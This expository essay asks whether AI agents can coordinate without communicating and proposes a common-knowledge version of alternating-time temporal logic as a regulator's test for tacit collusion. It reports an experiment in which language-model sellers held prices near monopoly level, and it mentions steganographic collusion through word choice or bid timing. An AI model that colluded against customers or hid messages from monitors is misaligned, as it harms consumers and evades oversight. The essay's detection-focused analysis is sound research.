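# Can AI agents coordinate without communicating? Alternating-time temporal logic with common-knowledge strategies as a test for tacit collusion

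## Tacit collusion, joint strategies and what a group can know

Tacit collusion is coordination on an outcome that harms others, such as high prices, without any agreement or exchange of messages. Economists know it mainly from markets with few sellers, where each seller watches the others and all hold back from undercutting. Alternating-time temporal logic (ATL), which comes from the verification of computer systems, is a formal language for stating what a group of agents can bring about whatever everyone else does. Later versions also account for what the agents know. The two subjects meet when companies hand pricing, bidding or negotiation to AI agents. A regulator or marketplace may find that several agents reached an outcome that suits them, with no messages between them in the logs, and must then decide whether the agents could have coordinated.

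*Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) describes an example of such a case, an experiment from October 2026 in which language models ran four competing sellers in a simulated market for 200 periods. In each period, a model received the prices of the last 20 periods, its own sales and profits, and two short notes it had written to itself. It was told to maximise long-run profit, with no mention of coordination or of its rivals' strategies, and it had no channel for messages. Each unit cost 1.00 to supply. The competitive benchmark was a price of about 1.33, at which no seller could gain by changing its own price alone. Sellers acting as a single monopolist would have charged about 2.05.

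Lee measured collusion as the share of the gap between competitive and monopoly profit that the sellers captured. Four copies of Claude captured 79 percent of it, four of Gemini 72 percent and four of DeepSeek 24 percent. Four copies of GPT captured none because their prices drifted above the monopoly level and customers stopped buying. Each seller had a strong incentive to undercut the others, since cutting its price to 1.50 while the other three stayed at the monopoly price would have raised its profit from 0.20 to 0.34 per period.

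These figures show what the sellers did, but not whether they had a joint plan available or merely ended up at high prices. Researchers disagree on this even for simpler pricing algorithms. Lee notes that some researchers attribute apparently collusive prices to algorithms that explored too few alternatives.

### Agreement, silence and hidden messages

The OECD's *Executive Summary of the Roundtable on Algorithms and Collusion* (2018) defines collusion as any coordination or agreement among competing firms that aims to raise profits. Collusion is explicit when the firms maintain it through an agreement, and tacit when they "are able to coordinate strategies without communicating", because each recognises that its results depend on what the others do. Competition law generally covers only explicit collusion. The definition of tacit collusion refers to an ability, which is what ATL formulas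 describe.

AI agents could also collude through hidden messages, a possibility that the OECD's two categories do not separate out. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a study for the Australian government, call this steganographic collusion and distinguish it from tacit collusion. Agents might hide a message in their choice of words, or in the size or timing of a bid. *When Numbers Start Talking* (2026) describes an experiment on this kind of signalling among language-model agents. The experiment compared agents that could talk openly, agents that could send only numbers, agents whose numbers were random and agents that could not communicate. The random numbers provide a baseline, since a code should do better than noise.

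Agents can collude tacitly without exchanging coded messages. Reid and colleagues describe an online marketplace in which several businesses each deploy a sales agent to maximise its own margin. Over many price changes, each agent concludes that rivals match price cuts, which shrinks everyone's margin, but often follow price rises. Prices settle well above the competitive level. An investigator who reads every message between the sellers finds no evidence of collusion, because the messages contain none.

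Sellers can use prices to signal to rivals who see them, which slightly blurs the line between communicating and not communicating. In a formal model, the modeller lists everything each agent can observe. If sellers see each other's prices, the list includes those prices, and the model then covers whatever a seller could infer from them. The model omits any channel the modeller has missed, so the reliability of a finding that agents could not have coordinated depends on how complete the list is.

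### Game structures and the ability of a coalition

The formal model is a game structure, which lists the states a system can be in, the actions open to each agent in each state, and the state that follows from each combination of actions. It also labels each state with the basic facts that hold there. For agents with partial information, the structure also records which states each agent cannot tell apart.

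*Some Remarks on Alternating Temporal Epistemic Logic* (Jamroga, 2003) gives a small example. A server and a client share a variable x with value 0 or 1, so the system has two states. At each step, the server either keeps the value fixed or allows a change, while the client asks for 0 or 1. Neither sees the other's choice until the step is over.

| Current state | Server holds | Server allows, client asks for 0 | Server allows, client asks for 1 |
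|---|---|---|---|
| x = 0 | x = 0 | x = 0 | x = 1 |
| x = 1 | x = 1 | x = 0 | x = 1 |

*Alternating-Time Temporal Logic* (Alur, Henzinger and Kupferman, 2002) gave the standard account of how to state abilities in such a structure. The formula ⟨⟨A⟩⟩φ is true in a state when the agents in the set A, called the coalition, have a joint strategy that guarantees φ from that state on, whatever the agents outside A do. Whoever writes the formula names the coalition's members in advance. A joint strategy is one strategy per member, and a strategy is a plan with an action for every situation that might come up.

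The goal φ contains one of three operators about time. "Next", which logicians write X, means that a fact holds after one step. "Always", or G, means that it holds now and at every later step. "Until", or U, joins two facts: p U q means that q holds at some point, now or later, and that p holds at every step before then. "Eventually" needs no operator of its own, since "eventually q" is the same as "true until q". In the state x = 0 the server and the client have these abilities:

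| Formula | True? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| ⟨⟨server⟩⟩ X (x = 0) | yes | the server holds the value |
| ⟨⟨server⟩⟩ X (x = 1) | no | the client may ask for 0 |
| ⟨⟨client⟩⟩ X (x = 1) | no | the server may hold the value |
| ⟨⟨server, client⟩⟩ X (x = 1) | yes | the server allows a change and the client asks for 1 |
| ⟨⟨server⟩⟩ G (x = 0) | yes | the server holds the value at every step |
| ⟨⟨server, client⟩⟩ (x = 0) U (x = 1) | yes | they keep 0 for as long as they like, then switch |

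Alur and colleagues explain this strict standard as a game in which a protagonist picks the coalition's moves at each step and an antagonist then picks everyone else's. A coalition that succeeds only when outsiders happen to cooperate does not count as able.

At the other extreme, the coalition contains every agent in the model, so no opponent remains and the standard becomes very weak. ⟨⟨everyone⟩⟩φ then means only that φ is possible. Lee's market is such a case, because the four sellers are the only agents and a fixed formula turns their prices into sales. Plain ATL, in which every agent always knows the current state, would count the sellers as able to hold the monopoly price forever because some sequence of prices does so. It would count any four sellers in that market as able to do this, including four that never came near the monopoly price, so any useful distinction has to come from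 what the agents know.

### The banker and the robber

In *Constructive Knowledge* (2007), the logicians Jamroga and Ågotnes tell a story about a safe that shows how knowledge limits ability. A banker knows the safe's code and changes it from time to time, but a robber does not know it. If someone in the vault types the right code, the safe opens. A wrong code shuts the vault door and traps whoever is inside.

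Under plain ATL, the robber can always open the safe. Any assignment of actions to states counts as a strategy, including typing 00000 when the code is 00000, 00001 when it is 00001, and so on. This strategy always works, but the robber couldn't follow it because the vault looks the same to him whatever the code is.

The remedy is to allow only uniform strategies. The notation q ∼ᵣ q′ means that the robber r cannot tell state q from state q′. A strategy σ for the robber is uniform if it prescribes the same action in states he cannot tell apart, that is, if σ(q) = σ(q′) whenever q ∼ᵣ q′. In a joint strategy, each member's strategy must be uniform with respect to the states that member cannot tell apart. The structure must also offer an agent the same actions in states that look alike, since otherwise the agent could distinguish them by the actions available.

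An agent can have a uniform strategy that works without knowing which strategy it is. Suppose the banker has set the code to 23087 and left. The strategy "type 23087, whatever you see" is uniform, and it opens the safe. The robber knows that such a strategy exists, because the code is some fixed number he could type, but he does not know which number.

An agent, whether software or a person, knows a fact in a state q if the fact holds in every state that the agent cannot tell apart from q. For each state the robber considers possible, there is a uniform strategy that wins from it, but no single uniform strategy wins from all of them. Philosophers call the weaker condition, that each state has a winning strategy, knowledge *de dicto*, and the stronger one, that one strategy wins from every state, knowledge *de re*. Jamroga and Ågotnes arrange the possibilities into four levels of ability,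 each of which implies the ones below it in the table. The last column illustrates the levels with cases at the safe, including a welded door that is not in their story.

| Level of ability | Condition | At the safe |
|---|---|---|
| Knowing how to win | The agent has a uniform winning strategy and knows which one it is | The banker, who knows the code |
| Knowing that one can win | The agent knows only that some uniform winning strategy exists | The robber during the banker's lunch |
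| Being able to win unawares | A uniform winning strategy exists, but the agent may not know that it does | A robber who suspects, wrongly, that the banker has welded the door shut |
| Happening to win | The agent may behave in a way that wins, but perhaps no uniform strategy describes that behaviour | The robber before the banker has chosen a code |

The weaker levels can behave oddly. Before the banker chooses a code, the robber has no uniform strategy that is sure to open the safe. Once the banker has chosen, the robber has one, although he has learned nothing new. Jamroga and Ågotnes single out knowing how to win as particularly important and natural. In a study of collusion, an analyst might search a model of a market and find a set of uniform strategies that keeps prices high. The analyst has then shown that the sellers are able to win, perhaps without knowing it, but not whether any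 seller could have identified its own part.

### How much an agent remembers

What an agent can tell apart depends on its memory as well as what it observes. A memoryless strategy depends only on the current state. Under perfect recall, a strategy may depend on the whole history, which is a finite record of the states and actions so far. The choice between the two affects which formulas are true when agents have partial information, but not in plain ATL.

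Jamroga and Ågotnes describe a company that wants to start production in a market that cycles through three phases: a bad market, a good time for small and medium firms, and an oligopoly. The company can wait, produce on its own or produce as a subcontractor, but its managers cannot tell the phases apart. If the market is bad at the start, a memoryless company, which must do the same thing in every phase, either waits forever or starts production at once and makes a loss. A company with perfect recall can tell its second period from its first, so it can wait one period and then start the kind of production that suits small firms. But its managers may not know that they started in the bad phase, so they may have no reason to choose this plan even though they can carry it out.

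A uniform strategy must prescribe the same action after any two histories that look alike to the agent. In *A Hennessy-Milner Theorem for ATL with Imperfect Information*, Belardinelli, Dima and colleagues (2020) say that two histories look alike to an agent with memory if they are equally long, the agent cannot tell apart the states at any matching position, and the agent took the same actions in both. Such an agent always knows how many steps have passed and never forgets what it did.

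Jamroga and Ågotnes chose memoryless strategies instead. They argue that agents seldom have unlimited memory, and logicians believed that no algorithm could check abilities in general for agents with both partial information and perfect recall. Lee's sellers fall between memoryless agents and agents with perfect recall, since they have 20 periods of prices and two notes of at most 40 words each. A modeller can handle such limited memory by making it part of the state, but this makes the structure far larger.

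### Mutual, common and distributed knowledge

A coalition, unlike the robber, has several members, so we must specify whose knowledge counts. Logicians define three kinds of group knowledge from the members' individual relations ∼.

Mutual knowledge means that every member of a group knows the fact. Its relation is the union of the members' individual relations, so it links two states if at least one member cannot tell them apart. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Common Knowledge* (2001) gives the example of students who each arrive for class knowing that the instructor will be late, though each may think that no other student knows.

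If a student now says aloud that the instructor will be late, the fact becomes common knowledge. Everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. The relation here is the transitive closure of the union, which links two states if a chain of steps leads from one to the other and each step joins two states that some member might confuse. Common knowledge can also come from sources other than announcements. A couple who lose each other in a department store may both head for the coffee bar without exchanging messages, because their love of cappuccino is common knowledge between them.

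Distributed knowledge is what the members would know if they pooled their information. Its relation is the intersection of the members' individual relations, so it links two states only if no member can tell them apart. For example, the company in the changing market can consult two experts. One recognises an oligopoly but confuses a bad market with the small-firm phase, while the other recognises a bad market but confuses the small-firm phase with an oligopoly. In the small-firm phase, neither expert alone can name a strategy that is sure to succeed, but together they can rule out the other two phases and so identify the right strategy.

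The table below shows all three relations for the same two experts. Each cell lists the phases that the pair must take into account for a given actual phase and kind of knowledge. The pair knows a fact in the sense named at the head of the column if the fact holds in every phase listed in the cell.

| Actual phase | Mutual (union) | Common (transitive closure) | Distributed (intersection) |
|---|---|---|---|
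| Bad market | bad, small-firm | all three | bad |
| Small-firm phase | all three | all three | small-firm |
| Oligopoly | small-firm, oligopoly | all three | oligopoly |

In the oligopoly, both experts know that the market is not bad. This is mutual knowledge but not common knowledge, because the expert on bad markets cannot be sure that the oligopoly expert knows it. That expert thinks this may be the small-firm phase, in which the oligopoly expert could not rule out a bad market.

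Jamroga and Ågotnes apply this to joint action by replacing the robber in the safe example with a gang. If the gang members can talk before they act, they can share what each has seen and work out the best strategy, so the relevant notion is close to distributed knowledge. If they must coordinate without communicating, each must separately identify the same winning strategy, know that the others can identify it too, know that they all know this, and so on, which "looks very much like common knowledge". They conclude that no single notion of group knowledge suits every situation.

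Sellers with no way to communicate resemble the gang that cannot talk. An analyst who credited them with their distributed knowledge would be assuming that they exchange information, which tacit collusion does without. Agents with partial information might confuse the actual situation with others, and versions of ⟨⟨A⟩⟩ for such agents differ in how many of these situations a joint strategy must win from. Belardinelli and colleagues set out three versions, and the most demanding uses common knowledge.

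## Two people arranging to meet: the common-knowledge test defined

Belardinelli and colleagues illustrate their three versions of ⟨⟨A⟩⟩ with two people who have to meet but cannot ask each other anything. It is 3pm Greenwich time. Agent 1 does not know whether she is in Paris or London, so she does not know her time zone. Agent 2 does not know whether the clocks are on winter or summer time. Agent 1 can go to the meeting now (g) or wait an hour (w). Agent 2 can go at 3pm (3) or 4pm (4) local time.

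In London in winter, the local time is 3pm. Agent 1 arrives at 3pm if she goes now and at 4pm if she waits, so the two can meet at either time. In Paris in winter and in London in summer, the local time is 4pm. In both cases agent 1 has to go now, because if she waits she arrives at 5pm, which agent 2 cannot choose. The table lists the pairs of actions as they appear in Belardinelli and colleagues' diagram of the game.

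| State | Local time | Pairs that succeed | Pairs that fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| s₁: Paris, winter | 4pm | g4 | g3, w3, w4 |
| s₂: London, winter | 3pm | g3, w4 | g4, w3 |
| s₃: London, summer | 4pm | g4 | g3, w3, w4 |

After this one choice, the pair stays forever in a state of success or a state of failure. The formula to check is therefore ⟨⟨1, 2⟩⟩ X success, which means the two have a joint strategy to meet.

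The model leaves out Paris in summer. Agent 1 cannot tell s₁ from s₂, but in summer she knows that she is in London. Agent 2 cannot tell s₂ from s₃, but in Paris he knows that it is winter. Together, these two confusions form a chain that links all three states. The common-knowledge neighbourhood of a state is the set of all states that such chains can reach from it. In this game, it is {s₁, s₂, s₃} for every state.

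If the two are in Paris, both know that it is winter, and agent 2 also knows that they are in Paris. But agent 1 thinks that they may be in London, where agent 2 could not rule out summer. The neighbourhood therefore includes a summer state that neither agent considers possible, because agent 1 thinks that agent 2 may consider it possible.

### Three sets of outcomes

In the definitions below, h is a history, and a single state counts as a history of length one. A path λ is an infinite sequence of states and actions. The letter σ stands for a joint strategy made up of uniform strategies for the coalition A, and C(h) stands for the common-knowledge neighbourhood of h. As before, h′ ∼ᵢ h means that agent i cannot tell h′ from h.

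A path follows σ if, at each step, every member of A takes the action that σ prescribes for the history so far, while the agents outside A do anything open to them. Belardinelli and colleagues define three sets of paths that might result when the coalition adopts σ at h:

| Reading | Paths that count as outcomes of σ at h |
|---|---|
| Objective | Obj(h, σ) = all paths that begin with h and follow σ from then on |
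| Subjective | Subj(h, σ) = the union of Obj(h′, σ) over every h′ such that h′ ∼ᵢ h for at least one member i of A |
| Common-knowledge | CK(h, σ) = the union of Obj(h′, σ) over every h′ in C(h) |

The truth clause has the same form for all three. ⟨⟨A⟩⟩φ is true at h if there is a joint strategy σ such that, on every path in the relevant set, φ holds from the end of the starting history onwards. The coalition must find one σ that works for the whole set, rather than a different σ for each starting history.

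Every history is indistinguishable from itself, so Obj(h, σ) is contained in Subj(h, σ). A single pair of histories that a member cannot tell apart is a chain of length one, so Subj(h, σ) is contained in CK(h, σ). A coalition that can reach φ under the common-knowledge reading can therefore also reach it under the other two, provided φ contains no further ⟨⟨ ⟩⟩ operators. For a coalition of one agent, the subjective and common-knowledge readings agree, because a chain of steps that the agent cannot detect leads only to histories that the agent cannot tell from the first.

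The formula p U p ("p until p") shows how much knowledge the last reading builds into ⟨⟨A⟩⟩. It is true on a path exactly when p is true at the start, so no strategy affects it. Under the objective reading, ⟨⟨A⟩⟩(p U p) means only that p is true. Under the common-knowledge reading, it means that p is true at the end of every history in the neighbourhood, which is the definition of common knowledge of p. Belardinelli and colleagues point out that a formula of this kind can express common knowledge only under the third reading.

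### Who can arrange to meet

A uniform strategy for agent 1 makes one choice for winter, when she cannot tell the cities apart, and one for summer. A uniform strategy for agent 2 makes one choice for Paris and one for London. That gives sixteen joint strategies, none of which works in all three states. Agent 1 has to go at once in winter for them to meet in Paris, and agent 2 has to choose four o'clock in London for them to meet there in summer. But then in London in winter, agent 1 arrives at three and agent 2 at four.

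For any two of the three states, though, some plan works in both:

| Plan | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Meet in | Miss in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | always goes now | 4 in Paris, 3 in London | s₁, s₂ | s₃ |
| Q | waits in winter, goes now in summer | always 4 | s₂, s₃ | s₁ |
| R | always goes now | always 4 | s₁, s₃ | s₂ |

The truth of "they can meet" now depends only on which states a plan has to cover.

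| Actual state | Objective | Subjective | Common-knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| s₁: Paris, winter | true | true (P covers s₁ and s₂) | false |
| s₂: London, winter | true | false (must cover all three) | false |
| s₃: London, summer | true | true (Q covers s₂ and s₃) | false |

In Paris, both agents know that plan P works. Agent 2 knows that they are in Paris, and agent 1 knows that P works in either city in winter. Belardinelli and colleagues ask whether agent 1 may reasonably count on agent 2 to do his part. Agent 1 cannot rule out that they are in London, where P requires agent 2 to go at three. In London, he could not rule out summer, when going at three makes them miss each other. So agent 1 does not know that agent 2 knows that P works, although agent 2, who knows that it is winter in Paris, does know that agent 1 knows it. Common knowledge requires every such level of knowledge, so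 this one failure makes the formula false.

London in summer is the mirror image. Both agents know that plan Q works, but agent 2 cannot be sure that agent 1 knows it, because if it were winter, agent 1 would have to consider Paris possible, and Q fails there.

London in winter is the most instructive state because each agent knows a plan that is sure to work, but the two plans differ. Agent 1 can't rule out Paris, and P works in both cities. Agent 2 can't rule out summer, and Q works in both seasons. If each follows the plan they are sure of, agent 1 goes now, agent 2 goes at four, and they miss each other. A phone call would solve the problem even if neither shared any facts about the place or the season, because either agent could dictate a plan.

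It is common knowledge in all three states that some winning plan exists, since each state in the neighbourhood has one, but no single plan is commonly known to win. The robber in front of the safe was in a similar position on his own. The common-knowledge reading therefore requires *de re* group knowledge, which means there must be a particular strategy that the members commonly know to be winning.

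### Earlier logics with a common-knowledge mode

Logicians had defined conditions of this kind well before the London–Paris example. In 2003, Jonker proposed "Feasible ATEL", a logic that Jamroga and Ågotnes summarise. It adds several versions of ⟨⟨A⟩⟩, each marked to show how the coalition can identify its strategy. The version marked C is true in a state q if one uniform joint strategy succeeds from every state that a common-knowledge chain connects to q.

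Jamroga and van der Hoek (2004), in *Agents that Know How to Play*, developed the idea into a richer language, Alternating-time Temporal Observational Logic (ATOL). Its operators distinguish the agents who act from the agents who know. In the notation that Jamroga and Ågotnes use, ⟨⟨A⟩⟩ with the subscript C(Γ) means that coalition A has a uniform strategy for the goal and that the agents in Γ have common knowledge that this strategy succeeds. Γ can differ from A, such as when a consulting firm works out a plan for a company's staff to carry out, or when one member acts as the "boss". Replacing C with E or D changes common knowledge to mutual or distributed knowledge.

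These modes correspond roughly to how much the members talk before they act. In London in winter, the two people give the following answers:

| Who must be able to identify the plan | States the plan must cover | Can they meet? | Talk needed beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 alone | s₁, s₂ | yes, with P | she tells him his part |
| Agent 2 alone | s₂, s₃ | yes, with Q | he tells her her part |
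| Both, by pooling what they know | s₂ | yes, with g3 or w4 | they share facts and choose a plan |
| Each separately | all three | no | |
| Both, as common knowledge | all three | no | |

Only the last two modes require no conversation, and they give the same result in this state. Their results differ in Paris, because each agent can identify P on its own there.

The case for matching silence with common knowledge rather than mutual knowledge comes from the gang of robbers who cannot talk before they act. Jamroga and Ågotnes write that something very like common knowledge of the winning strategy is "desirable" for such a gang, but they do not say that a gang without it must fail or that a gang with it will succeed. Their own proposal, Constructive Strategic Logic, lets whoever writes the formula choose the mode of knowledge. It evaluates ⟨⟨A⟩⟩ at a whole set of states at once and adds "constructive"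 knowledge operators that pick out the set. Putting the common-knowledge operator in front of ⟨⟨A⟩⟩ gives the same requirement of one strategy across the neighbourhood.

Belardinelli and colleagues credit the common-knowledge reading to Jamroga and van der Hoek and write that, to their knowledge, nobody else had considered it. That claim seems a little too strong, given Jonker's C operator. They add perfect recall, so their condition compares entire histories, while Jonker's and ATOL's compare states. They were interested in the reading because of a theorem about when two game structures satisfy the same formulas, not because they were studying silent coordination.

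### A stricter condition with a similar name

*Model-Checking Alternating-Time Temporal Logic with Strategies Based on Common Knowledge is Undecidable* (Diaconu and Dima, 2012) gives ATL a different semantics that is easy to confuse with this one. Each agent must make the same choice in all the states that form the coalition's common knowledge. Belardinelli and colleagues require one strategy to win throughout the neighbourhood, but they let each member act on private information within it.

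Removing Paris from the meeting example separates the two conditions. The remaining states are London in winter and London in summer. Agent 1 can tell them apart but agent 2 cannot, so the neighbourhood contains both. Under plan Q, agent 1 waits in winter and goes now in summer, and agent 2 goes at four. They therefore meet at four o'clock local time, and only agent 1 needs to know the season to arrive on time. Q is uniform and works in both states, so the agents can meet under the common-knowledge reading.

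No plan that satisfies Diaconu and Dima's condition works in both states. Agent 1 would have to do the same thing in winter and summer. If she always waits, they miss each other in summer whatever agent 2 does. If she always goes now, agent 2 would have to choose three in winter and four in summer, and he can't tell which season it is.

Under the stricter condition, every member can predict the others' actions at each step, because those actions never depend on anything private. This might suit a group whose members want to check on one another, but it suits a study of collusion less well, because sellers and bidders normally know things their rivals do not, such as their own costs. A plan like "charge the high price unless your costs have fallen" uses such knowledge, and a test that ruled out all such plans would exclude many ways to collude. The looser condition of Belardinelli and colleagues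 is therefore the better starting point.

### Uncertainty about the situation and about the plan

The common-knowledge reading is demanding when the agents are unsure where they are, but it is only as strong as the objective reading when they are certain. Suppose the neighbourhood contains only the actual history, so C(h) = {h}. The union that defines CK(h, σ) then has a single member, and CK(h, σ) = Obj(h, σ) for every σ. The same joint strategies therefore win under both readings, and ⟨⟨A⟩⟩φ has the same truth value. The subjective reading lies between the two, so it must agree as well.

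The argument requires that φ contain no further ⟨⟨ ⟩⟩ operators. Such an operator would refer to the coalition's abilities at some later history, where the neighbourhood could be larger because an agent who knows everything at the start may then lose track of what others do.

Suppose somebody announces to both people that they are in London and that it is winter. The neighbourhood shrinks to s₂, and "they can meet" becomes true under all three readings. Two pairs of actions succeed there, g3 and w4. The announcement does not tell either person what the other will do, and the definition does not specify how they would settle on the same pair.

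The situation, in this sense, includes the past. If agent 2 cannot see what agent 1 did a moment ago, and the state does not reveal it, then the neighbourhood includes histories in which agent 1 acted differently. No history includes what agent 1 is about to do. When the formula is true, the members have common knowledge that the goal φ comes about if everyone follows σ, but they need not know that everyone will.

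Sierra Miranda and Studer (2025), in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge of Strategies*, build a logic that separates the two kinds of uncertainty. They observe that most earlier work takes one of two extremes. In an "uninformed" semantics, agents know only their own strategies, while in an "informed" one, all strategies are common knowledge. Their own models add a list of who knows whose strategy. The entry *ab* means that agent a knows agent b's strategy, and *abc* means that a knows that b knows c's strategy. A list can be infinite, so it can express common knowledge of strategies.

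Their smallest example has two agents, a and b, who can see everything. Agent a will take either action α, which makes p true, or action β, which makes q true. Suppose a's strategy is to take α. If b knows this, b knows that p will be true. Otherwise, b knows only that p or q will be true. The starting position is the same in both cases, and both agents can tell it apart from any other, so its neighbourhood contains only one history. The common-knowledge reading of ⟨⟨A⟩⟩ therefore gives the same result in both cases.

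In the binary consensus problem, all agents must settle on the same one of two values. Sierra Miranda and Studer show that to solve it, agents need common knowledge of their strategies, not just knowledge of the situation.

Knowing other agents' strategies can also make an agent better informed about the situation. Sierra Miranda and Studer discuss Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players have incomplete information. A player who knows a teammate's strategy can learn from the teammate's move, and in the position they study, the teammate can safely make the move only because she knows the player can draw this inference. The neighbourhood C(h) leaves such inferences out. It includes every history that fits the observations, even one in which a partner made a move that σ would never prescribe. In the middle of a game, the common-knowledge reading may therefore be too strict for agents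 who know one another's strategies well, since σ has to win even from histories that those agents could have ruled out.

### The test as two claims

Under the test proposed here, a coalition A can coordinate tacitly on φ exactly when ⟨⟨A⟩⟩φ is true under the common-knowledge reading. Applying these logics to collusion is new, and the logicians named above make no claims about cartels or pricing software.

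To apply this test to a market, an analyst would name some or all of the sellers as the coalition and treat customers and any other sellers as outsiders. The goal φ would describe the harmful outcome, such as G (price ≥ 1.80), which means that the price never falls below 1.80. The analyst would then list which histories each seller cannot tell apart, build the neighbourhood of the actual history, and look for one joint strategy that achieves φ from every history in that neighbourhood.

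"Exactly when" joins two claims, which can fail independently:

- **Sufficiency:** if ⟨⟨A⟩⟩φ is true under the common-knowledge reading, the members of A can coordinate on φ without communicating.
- **Necessity:** if the members of A can coordinate on φ without communicating, ⟨⟨A⟩⟩φ is true under the common-knowledge reading.

If sufficiency holds, a regulator who finds that a group of pricing agents passes the test has shown that they could keep prices high without communicating, even if they have never done so. If necessity holds, a group that fails the test could not have coordinated tacitly, so an investigator who still sees high prices should look for a hidden channel or another explanation. A marketplace could then prevent tacit coordination by withholding enough information from the sellers to make the formula false.

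To check either claim, we need to define "can coordinate". We take it to mean that the agents have a reliable way to succeed together, so success by luck doesn't count. If both people in Paris toss a fair coin to choose their action, they meet one time in four, which does not refute necessity. A method that let them meet reliably without common knowledge would refute it. A group that passes the test but has no reliable way to act together would refute sufficiency. We can look for such a group among those that know their situation completely, because the single-history result shows that they pass whenever any joint strategy works.

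Being able to coordinate is also different from wanting to. The two people in the example both want to meet, so each will do their part in any plan that works. But in Lee's simulated market, each seller could raise its immediate profit by undercutting the rest. ⟨⟨A⟩⟩φ describes what happens if every member follows the joint strategy, not whether a member would gain by abandoning it. Sufficiency, as stated, concerns only ability, so a regulator who wants to predict high prices would also have to account for the sellers' incentives.

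## Two robots playing cards: success without common knowledge

A group that coordinates reliably without messages but fails the common-knowledge test would refute the necessity claim. Jamroga and Ågotnes describe a candidate in a card game they call Gambling Robots.

Robots a and b play as a team with a deck of three cards: an Ace, a King and a Queen. The environment deals each robot one card and leaves the third in the deck. Each robot sees only its own card. The Ace beats the other two, and the King beats the Queen. The robots then move simultaneously. Robot a keeps its card or exchanges it for the one in the deck. Robot b keeps the ranking or changes it only so that the Queen beats the Ace. The team wins if a ends up with the better card.

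Each deal below lists a's card first and b's second.

| Deal | Card in the deck | Moves that win |
|---|---|---|
| (Ace, King) | Queen | a keeps, whatever b does |
| (Ace, Queen) | King | anything except a keeping while b changes the ranking |
| (King, Queen) | Ace | anything except a exchanging while b changes the ranking |
| (King, Ace) | Queen | only a exchanging while b changes the ranking |
| (Queen, Ace) | King | only a keeping while b changes the ranking |
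| (Queen, King) | Ace | a exchanges, whatever b does |

The team can win every deal if someone tells it the cards. If the six deals are equally likely and both robots move at random, they win half the time.

### Six deals in a ring

A robot that sees its own card can't tell which of the other two cards its partner holds. Each deal therefore has two neighbours, one that a confuses with it and one that b does. The links form a ring:

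(Ace, King) –a– (Ace, Queen) –b– (King, Queen) –a– (King, Ace) –b– (Queen, Ace) –a– (Queen, King) –b– (Ace, King)

The common-knowledge neighbourhood of any deal is the whole ring, so the robots pass the test only if one uniform joint strategy wins all six deals. No such strategy exists, because when a holds the Queen, it has to keep the card if b has the Ace and exchange it if b has the King, but it can't tell which card b has. Under the common-knowledge reading, ⟨⟨a, b⟩⟩ X win is therefore false in every deal.

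The best the robots can do is this:

| Card held | Robot a | Robot b |
|---|---|---|
| Ace | keeps | changes the ranking |
| King | exchanges | does either |
| Queen | exchanges | leaves the ranking alone |

This plan wins every deal except (Queen, Ace). If robot a keeps a Queen instead, the team wins (Queen, Ace) but loses (Queen, King). Every uniform strategy loses at least one of those two deals, so none can win more than five of the six.

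The robots need no prior agreement to find this plan. Leaving the ranking alone always wins when b has the Queen and never wins when b has the Ace, so b can work out its part from the rules. If a expects b to do so, a can see that keeping an Ace always wins, and so does exchanging a King. Only a's choice with a Queen is a gamble, and b's part is the same whichever option a picks.

### When both robots know they can win

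Suppose the deal is (Ace, Queen). Robot a considers (Ace, King) and (Ace, Queen) possible, while robot b considers (Ace, Queen) and (King, Queen) possible. The plan wins in all three deals, so each robot knows that it works. Each also knows that the other knows this.

At the next level, a does not know that b knows that a knows that the plan works. Robot a thinks b may hold the King. If b did, b would think a may hold the Queen, and if a held the Queen, a would think b may hold the Ace. The plan fails in that last deal, (Queen, Ace), which is the real deal with the cards swapped. Each robot can rule it out by looking at its own card, but it still makes the formula false.

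In this deal, b can even win on its own, because it holds the Queen and leaving the ranking alone wins whatever a does. If the analyst tests b alone, the neighbourhood shrinks to the two deals that b cannot tell apart, and ⟨⟨b⟩⟩ X win is true. Adding a to the coalition adds a's uncertainty, and the formula becomes false. This could not happen in plain ATL, where a larger coalition can do everything a smaller one can. An analyst who wants to rule out tacit coordination among five sellers should therefore run the test on every subset of them, because a pair might pass it even if the full group fails.

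Even when subsets are tested too, passing the test is not necessary for success. In (Ace, King), neither robot passes alone, because b's move makes no difference and a can't be sure of winning without b's help if b has the Queen. Although they fail the test, the robots are certain to win if they follow the plan, which wins in every deal that either robot considers possible there. (Jamroga and Ågotnes write that the robots lack a strategy they both know to win in (Ace, King). That seems to be a slip, because the plan above is such a strategy under their own rules.)

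Before the deal, a win is not certain, so the result depends on what probability counts as reliable. Five wins in six is far better than the one in two that random play would give, and a price-fixing scheme that fails one month in six would be little better for customers than one that never fails. The wording of the goal also matters. If a group keeps the price up in each period with probability 5/6, independently, it keeps it up for ten periods in a row only about 16 percent of the time. A goal such as "the price never falls below 1.80" would then make a fairly successful group look nearly harmless.

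### Generals with a messenger

The strongest support for the necessity of common knowledge comes from computer science. *Knowledge and common knowledge in a distributed environment* (Halpern and Moses, 1990) analyses two generals camped on opposite hills above an enemy. They win if they attack together, but a general who attacks alone loses. They start with no plan and can communicate only through a messenger the enemy may capture.

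General A sends General B the message "attack at dawn". A won't attack without knowing that the message arrived, so B sends a confirmation. B then needs to know that the confirmation arrived, and so on. No number of messages is enough. If some number were, the sender of the last message would attack without knowing whether it had arrived. The receiver would then have to attack even if it hadn't, so the last message would be unnecessary. By the same reasoning, the generals could drop each earlier message until none was left.

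Halpern and Moses trace the failure to a lack of common knowledge. Suppose the generals follow fixed rules that guarantee neither ever attacks alone. If A attacks, he would also attack in any other situation that looks the same to him, because his rules depend only on what he has seen. The guarantee means that B attacks in all those situations too, so A knows that both are attacking. By the same reasoning, B knows it as well. Since this holds in every situation the rules can produce, they also know that they both know it, and so on. The generals can therefore attack only if the attack is common knowledge. Unreliable messages can't create common knowledge that the generals would lack if no messages got through, so they never attack.

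This proof is correct, but it applies only when coordination is guaranteed in every situation that might arise. The robots' plan loses one deal, so its success in the other five is consistent with the theorem. An analyst could rescue much of the claim that common knowledge is necessary by defining "can coordinate" as "can never fail", but hardly any real group would meet that definition. Halpern and Moses themselves note that real generals could probably make do with a weaker guarantee. They add that, if messages usually arrive, some rules make it very likely that when one general attacks, the other does too.

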